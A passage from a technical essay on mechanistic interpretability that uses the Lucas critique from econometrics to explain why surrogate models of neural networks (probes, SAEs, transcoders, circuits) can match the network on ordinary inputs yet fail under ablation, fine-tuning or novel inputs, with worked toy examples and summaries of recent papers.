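| Ordinary input after retraining to $y = 3a - 3b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

### Broken correlations in a frozen network

Ablation, steering and the unfamiliar input leave the network's equation unchanged, but they break the equality of $a$ and $b$, on which both surrogates relied. Haavelmo would have called $y = 2a$ a confluent relation, because it follows from $y = 3a - b$ and $a = b$ together and can fail when either does.

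Lucas's argument also requires forward-looking people who, as Kitagawa and Martinalli note, change their behaviour once they notice a new pattern in policy. A frozen network does not adapt in this way, because its weights stay the same however often a researcher ablates $b$. A language model may compute something like a forecast from its prompt, perhaps of what the user will ask next, but its fixed weights determine how it does so. Even self-repair, where later layers partly compensate for an ablated component, results from weights the network already had before the ablation.

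The frozen case is therefore easier, but it lacks a protection that economists have. They can often trust a reduced form for a modest intervention because people are unlikely to notice it. In the network, adding only 0.01 to $a$ raises the output by 0.03, whereas $y = 2a$ predicts a rise of 0.02 and $y = 2b$ predicts no change. These errors are small in absolute terms, but the predicted effects are wrong by the same proportion as for a large change.

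### Fine-tuning and re-optimisation

Fine-tuning changes the equation itself. Suppose a developer wants the network to output 0 on ordinary inputs, holds the weight on $a$ fixed and trains only the weight on $b$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a weight to reduce the error. It will move this weight from −1 to −3, and the network will compute $3a - 3b$. Both surrogates now fail on ordinary inputs. So does $y = 3a - b$, which matched the network on every input before fine-tuning but still predicts 2 when $a = b = 1$.

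The weights thus count as deep parameters when a researcher ablates $b$, but not when a developer retrains the network. Under fine-tuning they resemble the saving and investment decisions in Lucas's argument, because they are the solution to an optimisation problem and change when the problem changes. The new weights depend partly on things that do stay fixed: the training algorithm, the starting weights and the choice of which weights to train. If the developer had trained both weights, gradient descent would have adjusted them equally, because $a$ and $b$ are equal in every training example, and the result would have been $2a - 2b$. The two retrained networks agree on all ordinary inputs, but if we ablate $b$ at $a = 1$, the network with one trained weight returns 3 and the network with both trained returns 2.

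A structural model in Lucas's sense would have to predict that difference, so it would be a theory of how training turns data and objectives into weights. Developers can often do without such a theory because they can fine-tune a copy of the network and inspect the result, whereas a government can't test a tax on a copy of the economy.

The analogy is imperfect in other ways too. Households may react to an announced policy before it starts, but a network's weights change only after gradient descent has processed examples. Lucas also assumed that people had fully adjusted to the old policy and would fully adjust to the new one, whereas a developer may stop training before the network has fully adjusted.

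### An exact structure that is too large to understand

Unlike economists studying an economy, researchers know the full structure of a neural network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents a small network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes. One equation computes the first layer's activations from the input, another computes the second layer's activations from the first layer's, and the last computes the output. An intervention changes one or more of these equations, for example by replacing a neuron's equation with the constant zero or a simpler formula. Only the input comes from outside the model and nothing inside is random, so the input and the intervention together determine the output. Economists have to wait for a policy to change before they can observe its effect, but anyone who has a network's weights can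 find the true effect of an intervention by running the network, and can check a surrogate against as many interventions as available computing power allows.

Neural networks lack a simple structure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares deep learning models to the weather or an economy, since all of them involve many densely connected variables with complex, nonlinear dynamics. The weights are enough to compute any activation for a given input, but a list of billions of them explains almost nothing to a human reader. A surrogate has to leave out most of this detail, so the economic argument becomes a question about which omissions will matter when the network or its inputs change. Full access to the network does not settle that question by itself, because a researcher who never thinks to separate $a$ from $b$ will never see the surrogates fail.

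### Why ordinary data cannot choose

Consider every surrogate of the form $y = wa + vb$. Its average squared error on ordinary inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(3a - b - wa - vb)^2\big] = (2 - w - v)^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$$

which is zero whenever $w + v = 2$. The surrogates that fit perfectly include $2a$, $2b$, the true $3a - b$ and also $100a - 98b$. This is non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Suppose we add runs in which we set $b$ to zero. They contribute an error of $(3-w)^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, which vanishes only at $w = 3$, and then $v$ must be −1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the general rule: as long as some surrogate answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the set of surrogates that do.

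Researchers often break such ties by choosing the simplest candidate, but here that gives a wrong answer. The surrogates $2a$ and $2b$ use one variable each and the truth uses two, so a sparsity penalty like the one in sparse autoencoders ranks the truth below both. The penalty also gives no reason to prefer $2a$ to $2b$.

*Dead Salmons* traces non-identifiability to two sources. The first is underspecification, where several models predict the data equally well and the data do not show which of them would generalise. This is the problem with $3a - b$, and the paper finds it mainly in probes, SAEs and other predictive methods. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. In the earlier network with nodes $A$ and $B$, for example, ablating either node alone changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at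 a time may conclude that neither matters. Overdetermination mostly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

The paper recommends using a narrower class of surrogates to address underspecification and richer interventions to address overdetermination. Narrowing the class works only if it still contains the correct surrogate. In the $3a - b$ example, an intervention works better because a single ablation resolves the ambiguity, which no preference for simplicity could do.

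### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should say which rung each claim is on. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, such as whether $b$ predicts the output. On ordinary inputs it does so perfectly. Questions on the second rung are about intervention, such as how much the output changes on average if we set $b$ to zero. It rises by the average value of $b$. Questions on the top rung are counterfactual and concern a single case, such as what the output would have been with $b$ at zero on an input where $a = b = 1$ and the output was 2.

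Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer, but the computation that determines refusal may happen elsewhere. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested. It may still fail on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals.

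Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

They also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for questions about activations. A network is deterministic, so we can rerun the same input with $b$ set to zero and read off the answer, 3, whereas economists can't rerun 1974 with a different interest rate. Verification is difficult when the question concerns a concept such as honesty, because someone must decide which change to the activations alters only honesty.

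Pearl and Elias Bareinboim also worked out when a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another, a property they call transportability. In the example, ablating $b$ raises the output by $b$, so the average measured effect is +1 on ordinary inputs, where $b$ averages 1, and would be −1 on unfamiliar inputs, where $b$ averages −1. The measured effect does not transport, but the new effect can be calculated from the coefficient of $b$, which is unchanged, and the new average of $b$. After the network is fine-tuned to $3a - 3b$, the old coefficient no longer gives the correct effect either.

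Joshi and colleagues believe that unexamined assumptions about transport explain many failures of model editing, such as edits that stop working when a user rephrases the prompt. They consider it an open research question whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will affect, but they already offer a list of conditions to check. One variant of the SAE, trained on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts, provably recovers those concepts if the pairs vary enough. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, this variant cannot separate them, for the same reason that ordinary inputs cannot separate $a$ from $b$.

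### Interventions that leave the tie in place

Interventions don't always find the right mechanism, because some preserve the correlation they should break. Let $s = (a+b)/2$ be the average of the two activations and $d = a - b$ their difference. On ordinary inputs, $d$ is zero and $s$ equals both $a$ and $b$. Suppose a researcher decides that the network stores $b$ in $s$, and copies $s$ from a run with $a = b = 4$ into a run with $a = b = 1$. The difference stays at zero, so $a$ and $b$ both become 4 and the network outputs 8, as $y = 2b$ predicts. Every swap of this kind matches the prediction, so $y = 2b$ has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, but $y = 2a$ would also score 100%. If the researcher copies only $b$, the network outputs 3 − 4 = −1, while $y = 2b$ predicts 8 and $y = 2a$ predicts 2.

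The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes the same point against a formal definition. It describes a causal model with two inputs that are always equal, and a simplified version that identifies the wrong variable as the cause of the output. The simplified version still qualifies as a causal abstraction, which roughly requires that every intervention on the simplified model has some counterpart in the original with a matching result. One commenter proposed adding to the explanation the explicit condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making it a good explanation of the mechanism. The condition is still very useful for anyone who only wants to know when a surrogate will fail, because it identifies exactly which inputs to worry about.

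Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far the problem extends. They study alignment maps, which are reversible changes of coordinates like the one from $a$ and $b$ to $s$ and $d$. Most researchers allow only linear maps. If the map can be as complicated as we like, the theorem states that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, as tested by swaps between inputs. The proof needs four more assumptions:

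- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to host the algorithm's steps.

The result seems to hold because the assumptions let the map work like a lookup table. If no two inputs share an activation, a flexible enough map can match each activation to the value the algorithm would hold at that step for that input. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

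They also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The candidate algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the two names occur. With a flexible map, it reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the largest model had finished training.

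The theorem is about which maps exist, and training does not always find them. In one test by Sutter and colleagues, accuracy was low when the sentences used names absent from the map's training set. On another task, in which a small network compared pairs of vectors, accuracy for one candidate algorithm stayed around 50% even with a flexible map, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity. A researcher who fits an alignment on some inputs and tests it on truly different ones therefore still learns something. Allowing only linear maps also helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and the misleading map to $s$ and $d$ was linear.

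An easier safeguard is to apply the same method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *Dead Salmons* tried this with probes for sentiment on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those at the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

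### The Lucas critique for learned world models

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests the economic argument on neural networks almost literally, but with the network as the surrogate and a simulated economy as the system it stands in for. The economies are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the standard structural models of macroeconomics, in which households and firms plan ahead. The networks are world models, which learn to predict the next state of an environment from the current one.

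Xu restates the critique as a proposition. Let $x$ be the state of the economy, $\varepsilon$ the random shocks, $\theta$ the deep parameters and $\pi_\psi$ the policy rule with settings $\psi$. The economy's next state is

$$\Gamma_\psi(x, \varepsilon) = G\big(x,\, \pi_\psi(x),\, \varepsilon;\, \theta\big)$$

A model that has learned $G$ can predict correctly once a new rule is inserted, but a model that has learned only the combined map $\Gamma_\psi$ still includes the old rule. Xu adds the restriction that the formula is exact only for quantities the past has already determined, such as the stock of machinery. Prices and other forward-looking quantities depend on what people expect of future policy, as Lucas argued, so a new rule changes $G$ itself and the structural model has to be solved again. Without the restriction, the proposition describes a frozen network whose inputs have changed.

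The networks learned from data generated under one policy and then predicted the same economy under another. The table gives a transformer's errors, scaled by how much each variable normally varies. The last column gives the errors of a transformer trained on the same number of examples, but drawn from a range of policies and unusually large shocks.

| Economy and policy change | Trained on old policy | Trained on many policies |
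|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, higher and more persistent public spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Job-search economy, more generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Economy with new firms, lower cost of entry | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Economy with sticky prices, central bank tougher on inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two-country economy, interest rates that respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Under the old policy, the networks' errors ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08. All five policy changes alter people's incentives, but the error is very large under only three of them. Xu explains that these three move the economy into states it had not visited, while the tougher central bank and the exchange-rate rule keep it in familiar states. Most of the added error therefore seems to come from unfamiliar states, which is Haavelmo's problem, and less from changed behaviour. However, the experiment does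 not measure the two effects separately, and an error of 0.19 is still more than double the worst result under the old policy.

Rough structural knowledge did not solve the problem. Under very large shocks, a linear approximation of the true model of the basic economy had an error of 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a simple network with no built-in economics. Broader training data did help, but Xu notes that the new policy lay within the range of policies in that data, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. Xu also notes that the structural model that generated the data was true by construction. Xu did not test whether wide-ranging data from a cruder source would have worked as well.

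The equivalent for surrogates of neural networks would be to fit them on activations from ablated and steered runs as well as ordinary ones. A few ablated runs are enough in the $3a - b$ example, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which correlations need to be broken.

### What researchers should aim for

The disagreement among interpretability researchers about what to do next resembles the one in economics. Joshi and colleagues take a position close to that of Hurwicz, who held that "structural" means nothing until one names the interventions. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions under which it should hold, and the rival explanations that their evidence cannot exclude. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

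Others want the true mechanism. The post *an ambitious vision for interpretability* aims for a full understanding of how neural networks work, and argues that this would make it much easier to find out what is happening when rival hypotheses are hard to distinguish. It cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. On this view, $y = 2a$ is a mistake even if the network never receives an input on which the formula fails. *Dead Salmons* allows for this view, but says that anyone who hopes to recover the one true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

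Pragmatists judge a surrogate by its measured usefulness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. It advises starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. This approach is close to Marschak's advice to begin with the decision a model has to inform. If the decision concerns only ordinary inputs, $y = 2a$ works as well as the true function and is simpler.

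Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little if an explanation could succeed there and still fail on the real goal. *balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic approach, also warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal. Both objections concern the choice of proxy and do not refute the pragmatic principle. A pragmatist who expects to ablate $b$ can include ablations in the proxy task, and $y = 2a$ will fail it. The pragmatic approach is weakest where the later use is hard to foresee, as it is in much safety work.

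Some sceptics doubt that neural networks have a simple structure to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms, and that more than a decade of research gives little sign that AI is an exception. If they are right, every surrogate small enough to understand will omit something that matters under some intervention, and researchers can only map where each one fails.

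Others accept that today's networks have a structure but doubt that it will stay the same as AI systems develop. Developers retrain their models, replace their architectures and connect them to outside tools. Suppose a later version of the example system computes $3a$ inside the network and leaves the subtraction of $b$ to a separate program. The system behaves as before, but a perfect account of the network would no longer include $b$. Researchers can study each new version, provided they have access to the whole system and time to examine it before people depend on it.

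## Experiments on small models built for the test

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a large language model well enough to judge whether a surrogate matches them. Researchers therefore build small networks whose computation they already know, fit a surrogate in the usual way and compare the two. One clear failure refutes the claim that a sparse surrogate with low error must share the network's mechanism. But we can't infer from it how often the same failure occurs in large models, where the data and the number of features are very different.

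### A memorised data point

Olah fits transcoders to a layer that computes absolute values. With ReLU as the function that sets negative numbers to zero, the layer's output for each coordinate is

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

In the training inputs, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data the transcoder finds almost exactly the layer's own features, two for each coordinate. Olah then makes 5% of the training inputs the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The layer does nothing special at $p$, but the transcoder now learns a feature for it, which adds this to the output:

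$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The special feature forms because of the sparsity penalty. With ordinary features, the transcoder needs three active features to reproduce the layer's output at $p$, one for each coordinate that equals 1. With the special feature, it needs only one. The resulting reduction in the penalty term of the loss is proportional to the frequency of $p$ times the weight of the penalty, and when Olah varied both, their product controlled whether the feature formed. The ordinary features for the three coordinates also shifted and no longer responded to $p$.

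The cost is error near $p$. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the special feature equals 3 − 2 = 1 at $p$, and suppose that the ordinary features stay at zero nearby:

| First three inputs | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the last row, lowering the third input lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs, although each of the layer's outputs depends only on the corresponding input. Training hardly penalises this, because random inputs almost never fall near $p$. If each coordinate is nonzero a tenth of the time, the chance that the first three all exceed 0.8 is one in a million.

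Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the conditions for this failure probably exist in language models too. But a language model may well have memorised such a passage itself, in which case a feature for it would be faithful.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, for the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians are

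$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Jacobian matching adds their squared difference to the training loss. Here it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Whole Jacobians are expensive to compute for a real layer, so Olah uses an average over random directions $v$ that has the same expected value, with $K$ a constant:

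$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In effect, training now includes small interventions that nudge each input in a random direction, and the transcoder must respond to them as the layer does. In the toy model, the feature for $p$ disappeared, but the ordinary features for its three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

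Olah presents this work as preliminary and points out two difficulties. First, a transcoder can get around a penalty on the size of activations by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but their slopes are steep enough to correct the Jacobian. Second, a perfect match may be the wrong target. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones that come only from the sharing. The penalty for mismatched Jacobians also constrains slopes only at the training inputs, so it guarantees little about inputs far from them.

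*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters against a sparse version of the MLP built from the layer's own neurons. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the full MLP's less well than the sparse version's did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity (which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles). Transcoder features that were essentially copies of single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' match. This is a problem because transcoders were adopted as an alternative to single neurons, which are hard to interpret.

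A surrogate can also have a low error but the wrong directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fitted surrogates to a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's normalised error was only 1%, yet the cosine similarity between its output directions and the true ones averaged 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465, even though reproducing its own input is an easier task.

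### A skipped step

A cross-layer transcoder has another way to save on active features, because each feature can write to several layers. For *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and every input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

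$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced every output using only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer along with the intermediate values. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, was just as accurate and did recover the second step.

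We can expose the difference by cutting the link between the layers. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the network computes $e = g = 1$ and $f = h = 0$, so $i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. If the second layer receives zeros in place of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, then $i = \text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$. In simplified form, the transcoder's feature for this input is

$$t = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) = \text{ReLU}(4-3) = 1$$

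and it writes 1 directly to $i$. Cutting the link does not touch it, so the surrogate still outputs 1.

Training rewards this shortcut. For some cross-layer transcoders, the training penalty counts only active features, so extra output directions add nothing to it. For others, the penalty also depends on the length of a feature's output directions, but it joins the directions for different layers into one vector before measuring that length. One feature with four directions of length 1 then adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to this part of the penalty, whereas four separate features with one direction each would add 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's direction separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

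Readers also questioned whether the skipped step matters. One commented that unfaithful circuits are a problem only insofar as they give wrong predictions off-distribution, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two circuits could give the same outputs even on those inputs and still compute them differently, as two correct methods of multiplication do. In their view, the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to teach us how the network solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

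The commenter's test is easy to do by hand with the simplified features. When $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = \text{ReLU}(3-1) = 2$ and $i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. None of the surrogate's four features exceeds zero, so the surrogate outputs 0. Cutting the link is also off-distribution, since it produces activations that never occurred in training. This surrogate therefore fails by the commenter's standard as well, and showing this does not require settling what faithfulness means.

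The toy model has only 16 inputs, so eight features can store the answers to all of them. No transcoder could do this for natural language, and the researchers accept that the shortcut may be less feasible there. Their evidence from real models is indirect. In cross-layer transcoders that they trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution accumulated steadily with depth. Different teams trained the two Gemma surrogates, so other differences in training may partly explain this result.

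The two kinds of surrogate can also lead to different explanations. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contribute to this prediction, and suppressing them changes it to "selling". In a made-up licence, the same kind of suppression shifts the prediction from present-tense verbs to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder has no such features, and its circuit looks like pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, so nobody can be sure which explanation is right. The per-layer transcoders might have added structure that the network does not use, although the effect of suppressing the verb features is some evidence against this.

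### Details that matter only on new inputs

A surrogate can also fail because it discards something that hardly matters on familiar data. Friedman and colleagues studied this in 2023 with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening one. From 200,000 training sequences, the researchers derived three kinds of test:

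- Seen structures have a pattern of opening and closing that occurred in training, but with different bracket types. `([])` and `{()}` share a structure.
- Unseen structures have new patterns within the old maximum depth.
- Unseen depths are nested more deeply than anything in training.

The networks were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths. The researchers then simplified the keys and queries of the second attention layer. With only four dimensions left, the low-rank proxy made the same predictions as the network on nearly 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures its predictions differed considerably from the network's, even though the network still answered almost perfectly. The clustered proxy had similar gaps. Someone studying either proxy would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

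The networks appear to count the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find the latest unmatched bracket. The strongest directions in the keys and queries encode coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. This is mostly enough for familiar sequences, but the proxy discards weaker directions that encode finer differences in depth. Even with eight dimensions, the proxy failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the network handled correctly.

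A third proxy erred in the opposite direction. The researchers replaced the network's attention, which blends information from several positions, with one-hot attention, which copies only from the highest-scoring position. This proxy matched the network closely on everything except unseen depths, where it did slightly better than the network. Suppose the correct bracket, a `(`, receives 40% of the attention and two `[` brackets receive 30% each. The blend favours `]`, but one-hot attention selects the right bracket and predicts `)`. A researcher who relied on this proxy would be too confident in the network. Even a surrogate that is not fitted to any data, such as one-hot attention, can therefore misrepresent a network off-distribution.

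Friedman and colleagues repeated the low-rank test on somewhat larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The transformers were trained on Java functions nested up to three deep and tested on deeper Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The proxies agreed with the networks less often on the new languages, but there was no discernible gap on deeper Java. The researchers suspect that other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next. The gaps were largest when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

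Fitting the proxies on more varied data might shrink the gaps without closing them, because a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two facts about a list of zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The two directions with the most variance separated the lists by the easy fact alone. A proxy that kept only those directions would have lost the hard fact almost entirely, however much data it was fitted on.

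### New combinations of familiar concepts

An unfamiliar input may be a new combination of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with artificial activations $y = Az$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one concept, from 0 to 1, and only a few entries are above zero at a time. There are more concepts than activation dimensions, as in the superposition hypothesis. The training data leave out certain combinations of active concepts, and the test uses those.

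A linear probe that is always right in training can fail when concepts appear in a new combination. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a probe tests whether the first concept is stronger than 0.5 by checking whether the first activation exceeds 0.5. In training, the second concept appears with either the first or the third, but the first and third never appear together. The probe is always right there, because the second concept doesn't affect the first activation and the third only lowers it. If the first concept then appears at strength 0.9 with the third at 0.6, the activations are (0.3, −0.6), and the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as no stronger than 0.5. An SAE whose encoder computes ReLU of the first activation would compute the concept's strength as 0.3 instead of 0.9.

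Sparse coding handles the new combination because it solves a fresh problem for each input. Given the dictionary of directions $W$, it searches for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries. In the example, if we allow at most two concepts and no negative strengths, only 0.9 of the first and 0.6 of the third produce (0.3, −0.6). An SAE replaces this search with a fixed encoder trained on past combinations. The search can also cope with far more superposition than a linear readout can. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, sparse coding needs roughly 920 activations and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has about 4,000.

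Sparse coding with the true dictionary classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When it also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, and more training data did not help them.

Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding on the SAE's own dictionary brought no meaningful improvement, because the directions in that dictionary were substantially wrong. Sparse coding also learned a poor dictionary when there were thousands of concepts. At 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was only about 0.25. The title's advice therefore works when someone supplies the right dictionary or the problem is small, and neither is true of a large language model.

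Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the method on activations from Gemma 2 2B, in eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations and 94.6% for an SAE. These differences are small, and the tasks include no withheld combinations because no public natural-language benchmark provides them. The finding about new combinations therefore comes entirely from the artificial data.

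### Subcircuits that remain tied

When a surrogate is a circuit made of the network's own neurons, researchers can test every candidate if the network is small enough. *How far can observation take us* trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, and listed all its subcircuits. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and each set worked with several choices of connections.

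Varying the inputs did not settle which subcircuit was right. The researchers added noise and tried values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), but the two best candidates, numbers 34 and 44, still performed too similarly to choose between them. When the researchers retrained the network without noise, the candidates differed more, but one was more robust to noise and another generalised better to distant inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network.

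Interventions on single neurons slightly favoured number 34. But when the researchers pushed neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values, every candidate stopped matching the network. For *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, they ran the network on pairs of inputs and swapped either the whole subcircuit's activations or everything outside it. Many candidates got perfect scores when the researchers swapped the subcircuit. Swapping the rest of the network singled out number 34, because this test shows whether the excluded neurons could also produce the answer. But the leading variants of number 34, which use the same neurons with different connections, all had identical scores. This happened in a network with four hidden neurons, where researchers can check every possibility, so a circuit that passes the same tests in a language model may have many alternatives that nobody has looked for.

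### Decomposing the weights

The tied variants differ only in which weights they keep, so the researchers proposed studying the weights directly. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a way to do this, called parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They define a mechanism as a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The method looks for simple vectors that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Every combination of these vectors is a possible setting of the same network's weights, whereas a transcoder can compute functions that the original layer could not.

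The first version was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more practical by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. An auxiliary network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high importance. A piece should therefore get an importance of zero only if we can remove any fraction of it without affecting the output.

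This does not remove the dependence on the fitting distribution, as the earlier network $y = 3a - b$ shows. Its weights are (3, −1), and on ordinary inputs $a = b$. We could split the weights into (3, 0) and (0, −1), but then both pieces matter on every ordinary input. The split into (2, 0) and (1, −1) looks better, because the second piece contributes $a - b = 0$ and we can ignore it. That leaves $y = 2a$, the earlier misleading surrogate. However, the decomposition still contains the second piece. If we ablate $b$ at $a = 1$, the two pieces together give 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct. The only mistake is judging the second piece unimportant based on ordinary inputs.

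The method of Bushnaq and colleagues did very well on toy networks with known mechanisms. The pieces it found had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true weight vectors, both in a network that compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions and in one that compresses 40 into 10. When the researchers inserted a layer that only copies its two-dimensional input, the method found exactly two pieces for that layer. A transcoder could divide such a layer into more and more, finer features, and Braun's original method failed on the network with the added layer.

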